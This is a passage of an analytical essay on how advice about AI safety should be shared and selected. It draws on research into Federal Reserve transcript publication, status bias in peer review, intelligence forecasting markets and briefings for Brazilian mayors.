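If the developer already has one evaluator, the public finds only half of the visible faults, since the evaluator has already found the rest. A second evaluator would find 25 new faults. Publication therefore finds more new faults than a second evaluator only if more than half the faults are visible. This probably favours publication for a forecast like *AI 2027*, whose faults were mostly in its reasoning and code, and a second evaluator for a monitoring system.

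The last row assumes that the two evaluators work independently. If they had the same training and looked in the same places, the second might find only what the first had found, and the total would stay at 50. Publishing would then be the better choice even with 40 visible faults. The example also favors publishing by assuming that someone reads everything carefully. METR's penalty for steep slopes was a visible fault, and it may have gone unnoticed for a year.

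## Whether an audience makes experts argue better or worse

One old argument for keeping expert advice confidential was that experts speak less frankly in front of an audience, which leaves critics fewer arguments to test. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, used it before Congress in 1993. He said that his committee on interest rates couldn't work if members feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). Within weeks he had largely lost that argument, and economists have been studying the consequences since.

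### Preparing more and dissenting less

Economic theory predicts that people whose careers depend on looking competent will prepare more when outsiders can see their work, which economists call the discipline effect. They may also avoid standing out, which is called the conformity effect.

A standard model by the economist Bengt Holmström suggests that discipline should affect newcomers most. In a simplified version, outsiders judge someone's ability by giving each new performance a certain weight:

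weight = clarity of the new evidence ÷ (clarity of the new evidence + what they already know)

Suppose that opening a meeting to outsiders raises the clarity from 1 to 3. If outsiders' knowledge of a newcomer is 1 on the same scale, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If their knowledge of a veteran is 9, it rises only from 0.1 to 0.25. The newcomer therefore has more to gain from a good performance and more reason to prepare.

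The conformity effect arises because competent people tend to agree with each other. Suppose each of two advisers is equally likely to be good or poor, and that good advisers are right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 50 per cent. An outsider should then put the chance that the first adviser is good at 57 per cent if the two agree and 40 per cent if they disagree. An adviser who is unsure of her ability can therefore protect her reputation by agreeing. One who knows she is good may instead exaggerate her differences with the other adviser to show it.

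### The transcripts in the archive

Greenspan's committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at a time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and they reused the tapes but kept typed transcripts. Members believed the tapes were all erased, and most learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members could expect the same for everything they said from then on.

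Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew they had an audience. Few real cases allow such a good test, because the members didn't choose the change and most didn't expect it.

Hansen and colleagues studied the meetings from 1989 to 1997, concentrating on the 19 people who were members at the time of the discovery. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a program to estimate how much of each member's speech went to each of 40 topics, such as inflation or trade. The program formed these topics by grouping words that tend to occur together.

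To measure dissent, they started from an earlier researcher's record of 1,205 times members had agreed or disagreed with Greenspan's proposals. They identified which topics were associated with disagreement and used them to estimate how likely a member was to dissent at a given meeting. This measure is indirect, since two people can talk about the same topics and want different interest rates.

Each meeting had two main parts. In the first, members gave prepared views of the economy. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others reacted. Discipline should show up mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

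After the discovery, members asked 29 per cent fewer questions in the policy discussion and made 16 per cent fewer statements, but spoke 30 per cent more words. They also quoted far more numbers in both parts. Members seemed to be reading out speeches instead of talking to each other. But the economy was changing too, and the Federal Reserve had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions.

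### Newcomers and veterans

To deal with these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of experience in the Federal Reserve system:

effect = change among newcomers − change among veterans

Anything that changed everyone's speech equally, such as a recession, cancels out. If people are protecting their careers, newcomers' speech should change more. The table gives the effect for a member with 20 years less experience than a colleague, as a percentage of the average before the discovery. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

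| Measure | Views of the economy | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech on data | +24% | (+6%) |
| Statements made | (−6%) | −34% |
| Questions asked | (−3%) | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | (−5%) | +9% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the prepared part, newcomers brought more data and chose topics that differed more from their colleagues', which fits the discipline effect. In the policy discussion, they joined in less, kept to fewer topics and became slightly less likely to dissent, as the conformity effect predicts. The effect on dissent was much smaller than the effect on questions.

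Hansen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with an imaginary discovery in October 1990, when nothing had happened. Nearly all the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as they should have been. However, the estimate for numbers in the prepared part was 47.5 per cent, almost the same as the 48 per cent in the table for the real discovery. They attributed this to noise, and it was too imprecise to count as a finding, but it makes the real estimate less convincing. For numbers in the policy discussion, the estimate for the imaginary date was a fall instead of a rise.

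### Influence on the chairman

If newcomers knew more but said less of what they thought, the committee could have ended up better or worse informed. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence. They treated a member as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, went on to talk about the topics she had raised. Search engines rank web pages similarly, by counting links from other important pages.

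After the discovery, newcomers gained influence over the committee relative to veterans. The gain was between 2 and 7 per cent within a meeting, depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured the similarity of topics, and between 1 and 6 per cent from one meeting to the next. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by between 2 and 12 per cent. Hansen and colleagues gave this result particular weight because Greenspan effectively made the decisions. They concluded that discipline had outweighed conformity. In a summary of an earlier version, they said they thought openness had brought more information to the meetings even though it produced "a more sterile debate".

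The influence measure may count some conformity as influence. If Greenspan returned to the same topics at every meeting, a newcomer who copied his topics in one meeting would seem to have influenced him in the next. Copying is less likely to explain the gains in influence within a meeting, because newcomers' prepared remarks had become less like everyone else's, but most of those gains were small. Newcomers could also have gained influence without being right, and Hansen and colleagues don't claim to have shown that interest-rate decisions improved.

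### Why studies of one event disagree

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already studied the same change and reached a gloomier conclusion. They used a record of the opinions members voiced in meetings, because formal votes were nearly always unanimous. Members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan once they knew that transcripts would be published. The 2004 working paper of the same title reported this for opinions on both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy.

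Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different comparisons. Suppose newcomers and veterans each voiced dissent 30 per cent of the time before the discovery and 20 per cent afterwards. Comparing before with after shows a fall of 10 points, but comparing the change among newcomers with the change among veterans shows no effect, even though both groups have become more cautious. The before-and-after comparison, however, could show an effect that the discovery didn't cause, since dissent could also fall because the economy gave people less to argue about.

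The measure of dissent matters too. Hansen and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared newcomers and veterans using Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent. Their own measure also showed no clear change in average dissent after 1993. Each team found clear evidence of more conformity only with its own combination of measure and method, so the loss of dissent is less certain than either study suggests by itself.

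Members' reasoning doesn't seem to have suffered. A separate analysis of the transcripts counted words that introduce premises and conclusions, and found that the prospect of publication had no independent effect on how often members used them. Members reasoned more when they disagreed more often and when they participated more equally. The chairman also made a large difference.

The newest study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), examines whether committee members' recommendations were right. It uses a model based on the committee's deliberations between 1970 and 2008 to estimate how often members recommended lower interest rates when the economy needed them and higher rates when it didn't. Openness led to better recommendations in recessions, and secrecy led to better ones in booms. Openness did better overall if both kinds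 of mistake are equally bad. These results depend on the model, because nobody can directly observe which policy was right.

Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that extra preparation explains much, since members already had large staffs to prepare for them. They think the main benefit came from members hiding their biases. A member who always leaned towards low rates, for example, would lean less when outsiders could see the pattern. If that's correct, publishing AI safety analyses could help even where advisers already work as hard as they can. An adviser with ties to a developer might be less likely to make excuses for it.

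### Students guessing the colour of a jar

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of having only one event to study. Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested 132 students in Zurich. In each round, a committee of two had to decide whether a jar was blue or red. Each member had a 25 per cent chance of being an expert, who learned the true colour. A non-expert saw one ball from the jar, and its colour matched the jar's only 55 per cent of the time. The two members conferred and then voted. The committee chose blue unless both members voted red.

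A third student, the observer, estimated how likely each member was to be an expert. Members earned more when this estimate was higher, so they cared about looking competent. In one version, the observer learned only the decision and the true colour. In another, she also saw the individual votes, and in the third, she could also read the whole conversation.

| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
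|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Everything | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

In private, members who share everything they know should go wrong only when neither is an expert and their guess is wrong, which happens 0.75² × 0.45, or 25.3 per cent, of the time. Under observation, theory predicts that each will vote for the colour of her own ball, because changing her mind would reveal that she isn't an expert. She would then vote correctly with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55, or about 66 per cent. When the jar is red, the committee fails unless both members vote correctly, so it fails 1 − 0.6625², or 56.1 per cent, of the time. When the jar is blue, it fails only if both vote incorrectly, which happens 11.4 per cent of the time.

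The students behaved roughly as predicted. When the observer could read the conversation, just over half of the claims to be an expert were lies, so members could not tell whom to believe. In private, under 1 per cent of these claims were lies.

The difference in total errors, 27.0 against 33.3 per cent, is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. It is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The differences for each colour are much clearer. Members also had nothing to prepare, so openness could make them less honest but had no chance to help by making them work harder.

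For AI, the most useful lesson may be that the effect of publication depends on the default. Suppose a developer may release a model only if every member of a panel agrees. If the panel behaves like the students, publishing its discussions will lead it to approve fewer dangerous models and hold back more safe ones. If the developer may instead release the model unless every member objects, publication will let more dangerous models through and hold back fewer safe ones.

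### Publishing the debate or the result

None of this research shows that experts do worse when the public can read their finished analysis. Even in the most private version of the experiment, the observer learned the committee's decision and whether it was right. The Federal Reserve's critics wanted to know how members had talked to each other. So Primack and von Hippel's compromise of publishing the facts but not the deliberation could still work, especially if the published report includes any remaining disagreements.

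The Bank of England does something similar. Members of its interest-rate committee began arguing freely on the first day of a meeting and reading prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues like this arrangement because publishing only the second day should encourage careful preparation without discouraging members from thinking aloud on the first.

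Publishing each person's verdict may still lead experts to mislead each other, even if their discussions stay private. In the experiment, when the observer saw votes but not conversations, 19 per cent of experts lied to their partners about the colour they had seen. In theory, experts should have been as honest as in private, but an expert could stand out more if her partner voted wrongly. A panel of AI reviewers might cooperate better if it published one joint report, though a reviewer who disagreed would need some way to say so.

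Delaying publication doesn't necessarily restore frankness. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years, probably because they expected to still care about their reputations by then. The studies don't compare different delays, so it's hard to say whether ten years would have helped. For a finished AI risk report, even five years would be far too long, since Anthropic promises a new one every three to six months.

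### Central bankers and AI advisers

Governors of the Federal Reserve serve full terms of 14 years, and even the least experienced has a secure and prestigious job. An AI evaluator may need a developer's permission to return the next year, and an engineer can lose her job, so both have a stronger reason to be careful than central bankers do. But the reader they fear most is often the developer, which usually sees the confidential version. Keeping the analysis from the public would therefore protect them as little as it would have protected Oppenheimer. Leaving an engineer's name out of her employer's copy would probably do more to help her speak frankly.

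Outsiders can also judge a central banker's forecasts against inflation and unemployment within a few years. But an adviser who warns of a rare catastrophe may never find out whether she was right, and her readers may not either. So publication might reward her more for looking thorough, by citing plenty of test scores, than for being correct. The newcomers of 1993 quoted many more numbers, but nobody has shown that they were the right ones to quote.

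The committee also had an unusually dominant chair, a role that *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) describes as uniquely powerful. At the Bank of England, where members are more equal, they have been about twice as likely as the Fed's members to vote against a proposal. Publication may therefore suppress less dissent on a panel of AI reviewers that has no single boss, or whose chair openly asks for objections.

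Central bankers' conversations would also be of little use to anyone planning an attack, and the Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts with only minor cuts. But AI reviewers deciding whether a monitor is safe have to discuss how someone could get past it, so they would have good reason to keep the transcript private even if an audience made them argue better.

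## Whether selecting by status or expertise improves the advice

If reviewers discuss a monitor in private, someone has to choose the reviewers and decide whose analyses they read. An organiser can choose by status, meaning standing or connections, or by expertise, meaning demonstrated knowledge. Often the choice makes little difference, since people tend to become well known in a field by being good at it. But the people with the most status are not always the most expert, and researchers have run experiments on such cases.

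### The same paper under different names

Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote a paper with his former student Sabiou Inoua. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Pandora's Box*. *Nobel and Novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which they and four colleagues invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a finance journal. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the paper, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

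Twenty-three per cent of the reviewers who saw Smith's name recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw Inoua's.

*Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, a summary by the same team, reports that 821 people agreed to review the paper and 534 sent reports. The three percentages come from groups of 101 to 110 reviewers whose invitations hadn't named an author, so Smith's fame couldn't have attracted friendlier volunteers, though some people dropped out after agreeing. The gap between Smith and Inoua has a rough 95 per cent range of 30 to 54 percentage points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

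Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5 per cent agreed to review Inoua's. An unknown author may therefore find fewer readers as well as harsher ones.

Suppose three reviewers screen an AI safety analysis, and it reaches a minister unless at least two of them reject it. If the reviewers decide independently and reject at the same rates as those in the experiment, the analysis would get through 87 per cent of the time under the laureate's name and 28 per cent under the junior author's.

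The experiment used one paper in one field, and few pairs of authors differ as much in status as these two. Reviewers also knew they were taking part in a study, and the result doesn't show which group judged the paper correctly. Someone with no time to read a paper could reasonably treat the author's record as evidence of its quality, but these reviewers had the whole paper and had agreed to assess it. An official who trusts a report both because its author is famous and because reviewers liked it may be counting the author's fame twice.

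### Half a committee without names

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe a similar experiment with real submissions to WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two pools, and each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who couldn't.

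When reviewers could see the names, the odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high for papers from famous authors, 1.58 times as high for those from top universities and 2.10 times as high for those from top companies. If a top company's paper had a 25 per cent chance of a favourable review with names hidden (odds of one to three), showing the names would raise that chance to about 41 per cent.

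The company result is the most worrying for AI because developers write so many of the analyses. But sceptical legislators may not admire a famous laboratory as computer scientists do, so the effect on them could be smaller or even reversed.

This test was less well controlled than the one with the laureate, because reviewers could say which papers they wanted. Those who saw names asked for 22 per cent fewer papers and tended to prefer ones from top institutions, so some may have been given papers by authors whose earlier work they already liked. The experiment also stopped before reviewers discussed the papers, so it can't show how many final decisions would have changed.

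Tomkins and colleagues describe several earlier experiments with mixed results. In the most notorious one, two psychologists resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, with invented authors from obscure institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. Some of those eight might have been rejected on resubmission even under their real authors' names, because reviewers disagree a great deal. When a large AI conference sent some papers through two separate committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers the first had chosen.

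In an experiment with 1,498 economics papers, hiding authors' names from reviewers made little difference for authors at the best and worst institutions. Authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were. So hiding names doesn't reliably help authors outside the elite.

Hiding names from reviewers may help newcomers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looked at 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that people new to a conference had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers saw names. Conferences differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it matters to anyone who hopes reviewers will hear from people who don't share their assumptions.

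Specialists might also reject new ideas because they conflict with what everyone in the field believes, which would be a fault of expertise rather than status. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined peer review at 49 journals and found little connection between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. Expert reviewers may be less hostile to novelty than their critics suppose, at least in work submitted to them.

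### Forecasters without secrets

People also defend small confidential groups by arguing that their members know things outsiders don't. American intelligence agencies have run one of the few large tests of how much such knowledge helps.

In 2010, US intelligence agencies set up a prediction market on their classified network. Analysts used play points to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, such as a nuclear test by a certain date, and the share price served as an estimate of the event's probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

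The government also paid for a public forecasting tournament, with questions on subjects from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it with volunteers who had no access to secrets. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best method put the probability on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. Each year the project put its top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

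Between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the agencies' classified market and the volunteers answered 139 of the same questions. The Brier score, the usual measure of error, averages the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The volunteers scored about 0.15 and the market about 0.23, so the volunteers' error was about 35 per cent lower.

Many people have since heard that superforecasters are 30 per cent better than analysts with access to secrets. The comparison doesn't show this, as technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) explain in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. The 0.15 came from one particular way of combining the volunteers' forecasts, and other ways did much worse:

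| Forecasters | How their forecasts were combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | The project's best formula | 0.15 |
| Analysts | A prediction market | 0.23 |
| Volunteers | A prediction market | About as good as the analysts' market |
| Volunteers | A simple average | Notably worse than the analysts' market |

The formula gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent. This can help because people forecast cautiously when they know they lack some of the evidence. If each lacks different evidence, the group should be more confident than its average member.

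For example, if a group's average forecast is 70 per cent and such events happen 85 per cent of the time, the expected squared error is 0.15. Squaring the odds turns 70 per cent into 84 per cent and cuts the expected error to about 0.13, even though nobody in the group has learned anything new. The project's researchers also picked the best formula after seeing the results, though they said several others came within 2 per cent of it.

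Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, confirm that the winning forecasts came from a pool that included ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. They say the company has no data on whether any single superforecaster beat any single analyst. The 30 per cent figure had appeared in a newspaper column in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed, so it can't have been based on the full results.

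The fairest comparison is between the two markets, where access to classified information gave the analysts no clear advantage. This weakens the case that a security clearance improves an adviser's forecasts. But the classified market may have understated the analysts' ability. One commenter on the Arb review noted that analysts could have been betting outside their specialties, with an expert on the Horn of Africa betting on the rouble, for example. A market also needs many traders to work well, and they are hard to get on a classified network.

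The value of secret information must depend on the question. Newspapers cover elections and border clashes closely, but they couldn't have told METR what Anthropic's unreleased models could do. The same commenter mentioned experiments in which people gave information more weight simply because it was secret. An official who receives a confidential AI forecast should therefore ask which of its claims depend on inside evidence, and treat the rest like any published forecast.

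### Ninety-nine forecasts from secret reports

The market was confidential but open to a wide range of intelligence staff, so it can also show whether a large confidential group does better than a small one chosen for its expertise.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 classified reports, each written jointly by some of the most expert analysts on its topic. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", so five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. Stastny and Lehner compared those estimates with the prediction market's prices on the same days.

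The estimates taken from the reports had an average error of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. The market had newer information, but this explained little of the gap. When the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, their error fell only to 0.394.

A published objection argued that the study had mostly measured the five readers' own forecasting ability. They had given their own forecasts just before interpreting each report, and may have found it hard to set those aside. Readers who forecast well also interpreted the reports accurately, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores across the five. By squared error, their initial forecasts were about as good as the market's. The objection also noted that traders could choose their questions, while analysts usually have to write about what their managers or policymakers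 want.

Stastny and Lehner anticipated some of this objection and found that readers' own views had only a small effect on how they interpreted the reports, but the objection makes that finding hard to accept. The study is therefore weak evidence that the wider group knew better than the experts, and stronger evidence that the experts wrote vaguely. Of the 83 forecasts that two or more readers interpreted, 22 received estimates at least 50 percentage points apart. If one official takes a secret report to mean 20 per cent and another takes it to mean 70 per cent, at least one of them has not learned what the experts think.

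The reports still seemed useful for their explanations. In 37 cases a reader moved her forecast away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of these her forecast became more accurate. The experts may have described the causes well and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. This is a good reason to give officials an AI analysis with its reasoning, even when the author is so eminent that they would accept the conclusion on trust.

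### Rank and accuracy

The market had little influence on the agencies that paid for it. One person involved estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports, and its funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials to find out why. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic politics. One called the market "disruptive" because it gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's. Another thought middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. An analyst who had ignored the forecasts said he had assumed they came from bored people without a real job.

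These were opinions, mostly from people who already knew the forecasting projects, so they can't prove what caused the neglect. More than half of the interviewees also blamed a lack of interest among decision-makers, some of whom don't find it helpful to know whether a chance is 20 or 40 per cent. Still, many thought the solution was a senior official who would champion the forecasts. Forecasters with demonstrated skill seemed to need the backing of someone with status before others would listen.

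An agency can't select advisers by accuracy if it doesn't record how accurate they are. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American intelligence agencies had no system for scoring their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman say in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in those agencies prefer to have colleagues criticise an analysis. Criticism can improve a report before anyone acts on it. But if senior people do the criticising and nobody checks the results later, an agency can easily mistake selection by status for selection by expertise.

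### Finding people who are usually right

Forecasting skill lasts, so an organiser can select for it. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that people with good records tend to keep them, and that intelligence test scores also help to predict accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small groups of top forecasters did better than larger groups of less accurate ones. Whether they used a market or gave their probabilities directly in teams made no clear difference.

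This is the best evidence for small groups, and a supporter of confidential circulation could fairly cite it. But the people in those groups had earned their places in an open competition. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) stress how much work this kind of selection takes, since organisers have to follow thousands of people through hundreds of questions over several years. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2 per cent.

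A shorter test would select too many people who were just lucky. Suppose a good forecaster gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and an ordinary one gets 60 per cent. After ten questions the good forecaster is ahead only about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half, but after 100 she is ahead about 93 per cent of the time.

Selecting advisers by their forecasting record suits some AI questions, such as what score a model will get on a test next spring, or whether a company will repair a fault by June. It doesn't suit the most important ones, because nobody can collect 100 resolved forecasts about AI catastrophes. An organiser has to hope that people who predict test scores well also judge catastrophes well.

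### AI experts, superforecasters and the public

General forecasting skill may not be enough to predict AI progress. *AI forecasting two years in* gives an example from a competition to predict scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many school and professional subjects. In 2022 the forecasters' median prediction for the following year was 72.5 per cent. A specialist had warned that this looked too low, because combining two existing methods should give about 74.2 per cent. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. The specialist was right that the forecast was too low, but would also have been surprised by how high the score was.

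The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger comparison in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in various dangers made predictions, then tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. The institute checked the first results in 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
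|---|---|---|
| The top score on a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The top score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The top score on questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability on average. Four results about one technology are too few to rank the groups, especially since one burst of progress could explain all four. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate.

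The institute has since started a regular survey that also includes members of the public, who have generally expected slower progress than the experts. If the experts continue to underestimate AI progress, most of the public will have been further off, but many of the questions are about 2030 or later.

The choice of advisers can matter more than how carefully they answer. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. A government that consulted only one group would get an estimate about eight times higher or lower than the other group's, and might not realise how much its choice of advisers had affected the result. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers, and superforecasters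 earned their title on questions about ordinary politics.

technicalities and colleagues found very few good comparisons of forecasters with experts in any field. The best one covered public health, and the two did about equally well. For AI, they suggested looking for machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting and choosing among them by results, though they gave only 40 per cent confidence to the view that this would be better than using generalists. Such people would have both kinds of expertise, but many would work for developers.

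### Strategy papers in private documents

Much early thinking about AI strategy circulated without any formal selection. Researchers at OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere wrote long papers as online documents and shared the links with people they knew, so people were more likely to see a paper if they had met the author or someone who had.

Some researchers outside these networks complained in online forums. One had heard that a fair amount of strategy work existed but wasn't "plugged in" to it, and couldn't tell whether to seek an invitation, press for more openness or start a separate public discussion. He preferred a separate discussion, because groups that work in different ways are less likely to have the same blind spots. He noted that Bitcoin had come out of an informal online forum rather than a university or company.

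Another participant said that people sometimes gave more weight to a view because they had heard that the person who held it had written a 200-page document about it, even though they had never read the document. People with friends in the network might have good reason to trust its members, but outsiders had no such reason and would be right to give the conclusions less weight. The practice could therefore make it harder to persuade anyone who was still sceptical.

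Defenders replied that good strategy work often contains information hazards and that bad strategy work only confuses people. They also thought a private process could lead to good public results. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long and widely read report on how advanced AI might develop, began as a set of private documents. Explaining rough ideas to strangers also takes time, as Soares had said of MIRI's work.

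The last point is a good reason to start with a few readers, as long as the author eventually publishes. The first is a weaker defence of the networks, because the author's friends aren't necessarily better at keeping secrets than strangers. An author should give a hazardous document to readers who need it and can protect it, but she has little reason to limit other documents to people she has met. Critics in the forums admitted that they couldn't tell how much good work the practice had produced or lost, because they couldn't see most of it.

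### Time to read ten papers

Officials still need filters, because a minister's adviser can't read everything. An open call for AI safety analyses would bring in advertising, repetition and confused theories along with good work. Some mistakes are also visible only to specialists, as the critic who misread METR's data file discovered.

Suppose an official receives 200 analyses, of which 20 are good, and has time to read ten. Well-known authors wrote 40 of the 200, including 8 of the good ones. She could also ask experts to make a shortlist, which would include 80 per cent of the good analyses and 10 per cent of the rest.

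| How she chooses ten | Good ones she can expect to read | Good ones she has no chance of reading |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0 |
| At random from the well-known authors | 2 | 12 |
| At random from the experts' shortlist | 4.7 | 4 |

Selecting by status has some merit, since in this example it does twice as well as chance and takes almost no effort. But it excludes 12 of the 20 good analyses, and if the official used it every year, the same authors would stay excluded however much their work improved. Selecting by expertise does much better but requires someone to read all 200 analyses.

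The quality of the shortlist depends on the people who make it. If they respond to names as the finance reviewers did, the official will go to the trouble of selecting by expertise and still get a list selected by status. She may also trust that list more than she would trust her own preference for famous authors.

### Hiding names, opening submissions and paying critics

The obvious remedy is to hide the names from the people who make the shortlist. This takes little effort, and the laureate experiment suggests it could make a large difference. It suits forecasts and policy proposals best, because a company's report about its own monitor reveals which company wrote it. Even without such clues, a program described by Tomkins and colleagues could identify who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications.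 Hiding names may therefore protect obscure authors from prejudice but leave famous ones with part of their advantage.

Anonymous review can also hide a conflict of interest. The American Economic Association gave up anonymous review in 2011, partly because reviewers couldn't see who might gain from a paper's conclusions. This objection is serious in AI, where an author may own shares in a developer. To address it, reviewers could score the reasoning before learning the author's name and funding. They could then change their scores if they explained why. The computer science conference followed roughly this order for half of its reviewers, who learned the names only when the discussion began.

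Open submission with expert triage addresses a different problem, which is that some people never get asked. An unknown researcher could send in her work without an introduction, and hiding names from the experts would give her a fairer hearing. The organiser would still need to know how much good work the experts were rejecting. In the example above they reject 166 analyses, including 4 good ones, so a second reader would have to read about 40 rejected analyses, on average, to find one mistake. An organiser who checked only ten would usually find none and might wrongly conclude that the experts had rejected nothing good.

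Paying critics helps when nobody would otherwise read a piece of work closely. A developer or government could offer a fee to anyone for each serious flaw they find in a safety case. Critics would not need a reputation or connections, and an organiser could later use their record of results to choose confidential reviewers. But paying per flaw encourages people to report trivial ones, and someone with expertise has to decide which are serious. If the developer decides, it has a reason to be hard to convince, much as it has a reason to choose lenient evaluators.

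Payment is also the easiest of the three to combine with secrecy. An organiser could first pay critics to examine published analyses, then invite those with the best records to read the confidential ones. The group would stay small, but people could join without knowing any of its members.

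## Which channel changes laws and decisions

An official who has read ten analyses may still act on none of them. To change a decision, good advice has to reach someone with power in time to act, and it usually has to overcome opposition from people who would lose by it. Researchers have studied how advice influences policy by looking at mayors, regulators and lobbyists, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI.

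### Briefing mayors about tax letters

The best experiment comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities to test whether mayors wanted research and whether they used it.

In the first of two experiments, 764 officials, most of them mayors, received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. They could give up some tickets to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes, and on average they gave up about $36 worth. Most then moved their estimates towards the result, though about a quarter didn't change them. They gave large studies more weight than small ones, but less than Bayes' rule implies under some simplifying assumptions. When one study had 10.9 times as many subjects as another, the rule called for 10.9 times as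 much weight relative to an official's earlier opinion, and the officials gave it 1.8 times as much.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described several trials of such letters, gave the size of the effects and handed out a summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders, and 81 per cent answered.

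Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors had attended, and they may have been unusually keen on raising taxes. To avoid comparing keen mayors with the rest, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, and then scaled up the difference:

effect of attending = difference in use of reminders ÷ difference in attendance

Attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 per cent. Inviting a mayor must therefore have raised it by about 4 points on average, so an organiser would have to invite roughly 26 mayors to change one policy. The 10.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95 per cent range from zero to 21 points.

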